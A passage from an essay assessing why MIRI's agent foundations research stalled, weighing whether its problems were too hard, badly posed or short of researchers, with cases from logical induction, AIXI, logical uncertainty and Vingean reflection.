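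*We are confused about agency* names Kosoy and Appel as exceptions to its criticism because they attack the general confusion about agency directly and are very good at it. It adds that some researchers should be doing this. One response to the essay is that the trouble lies in expected utility maximisation, the standard theory, whose many limitations suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. But these limitations may only show that reasoners with limited computing power need different models for different purposes. In that case, the search for a single theory is badly posed, though many of the smaller questions are not.

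Kosoy objected to MIRI's starting point. She prefers learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve from experience. Learning theorists first state what an agent should accomplish, then ask what kind of agent could do it and how much computation it would need. In her view, research based on logic usually starts with a design for the agent, often one that no computer could run. She later noticed that her own theories had features resembling logic, and took this as a sign that learning theory might show which kind of logic an agent needs, without anyone having to guess.

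The history of logical induction partly supports Kosoy. MIRI's breakthrough came from combining a paper about logic with one about learning, and it judged the result by whether a competing strategy could keep profiting from it. But her approach hasn't yet produced everything she wants, since infra-Bayesian physicalism still has no guarantees about learning.

*What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, a discussion that began after MIRI gave up its main line of research, includes proposals for different starting points. One was to start with simple systems, modelling viruses, then cells, then whole organisms, and see which principles also apply to powerful agents. The body's defences against cancer, for instance, stop some of its parts from pursuing their own growth at the expense of the whole. Another proposal was to explain how neural networks work, since they already show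 some intelligence. A third participant thought the difficulties were a reason to check the philosophical foundations again. None of these proposals came with a result showing that its starting point was better.

### Whether more people would have helped

Few people ever worked on these problems full time, and for a while a lack of money was part of the reason. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had doubts about the research. Here the belief that the problems were badly chosen led to the shortage of researchers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

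A lack of money can't explain what happened later. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That would cover nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. By 2020 MIRI was spending about twice that budget, but most of its growth had gone into the engineering programme, and it hadn't tried to expand the agent foundations team.

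The best-placed organisation therefore chose to move on, which is a serious objection to blaming a shortage of researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the problems as well as anyone and had money to spend on them. But the researchers did not necessarily lose hope when their leaders did, and they left to continue the work independently.

MIRI's secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to contribute. The subject had never attracted many academics, and Soares thought the problems were often poorly suited to universities. One academic reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not excited by the particular problems, and thought MIRI's researchers lacked a computer scientist's sensibilities.

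Dewey took the small number of supporters among AI researchers as evidence against the agenda. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, but he thought it was a major step forward for philosophy and attributed their lack of interest to social factors and poor communication. He said he treated the two cases differently because a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group for the rest of the agenda. The favourable review of logical induction that Open Philanthropy received in 2017 was a step towards such support, but it was only one review.

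New employers have begun to appear, including Resolution (formerly Sequent), which was recruiting for agent foundations research by August 2026. Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution had offered him a research post and then withdrawn the offer for reasons unrelated to the research. If such organisations grow, they will provide a better test of what more researchers can achieve.

### Checking the explanations against the cases

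If a problem is too hard, progress should stall even when capable people work on it. If it is badly posed, progress should start once someone changes the question. If it only lacks researchers, newcomers should make progress on the question as it stands and find fairly easy work that nobody has done. The cases are hard to interpret because newcomers often bring a new question.

Work on AIXI and reflective oracles is the best evidence for a shortage of researchers. Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem left part of the original question open until Wyeth and colleagues published the missing theorem in 2025. That same year, Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody had proved the long-held assumption that joint AIXI would fail. Neither advance needed a new way of posing the problem. Two people who worked on the 2016 paper also worked on the 2025 one, so the progress came from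 renewed attention as well as from new people. This work also concerns agents with unlimited computing power, so it provides little evidence about whether more researchers would solve the problem for real machines.

Work on logical uncertainty has progressed most when researchers changed the question. Demski and Garrabrant described the five-and-ten problem in 2019 but had no satisfactory solution. Four years later, Demski and two colleagues solved a repeated version by judging an agent only on the actions it takes. ARC couldn't define a good heuristic estimator, but when it tried to beat random sampling instead, it found a method that does so for wide networks with random weights.

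In both cases some of the same people or the same organisation had worked on the earlier version, so changing the question probably mattered more than adding new researchers. But the new questions were also narrower. The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents does not cover beliefs about logic, and a network with random weights is much easier to analyse than a trained one. Progress on the narrower questions may mean that the original ones were badly posed, or only that they were harder. Eisenstat's untrollable prior made progress on the 2014 question about logical priors more or less as Soares and Fallenstein had asked it, so not every question needed changing.

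Vingean reflection is the problem most likely to be simply hard. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Christiano, Fallenstein, Kumar, Critch and Eisenstat worked on it or closely related questions between 2012 and about 2018. They tried proofs, probabilities, proofs of limited length and logical inductors. None of these methods gives an agent good reason to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

The lack of progress after 2018 is much weaker evidence, because hardly anyone was still working on the problem. Payor's 2025 result grew out of a much older comment, which suggests some accessible ideas had gone unexplored. The problem may be both hard and neglected.

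None of these cases tests Dewey's doubt that the research will be useful, because a solvable, well-posed problem can still be irrelevant to real AI systems. If he is right, nobody will use an axiomatic theory of reasoning to find or prevent a fault in a real system. That prediction has held so far, since none of the 26 works reports such a use. ARC's experiments on small language models came closest to a practical application, but the method based on heuristic reasoning performed worse than importance sampling.

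In 2016, the advisers doubted the research most confidently for a future in which deep learning leads to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems still depend on deep learning, so that future looks more likely than it did. Soares replied that basic research might change which kind of AI people build first, but there is no sign that this research has done so.
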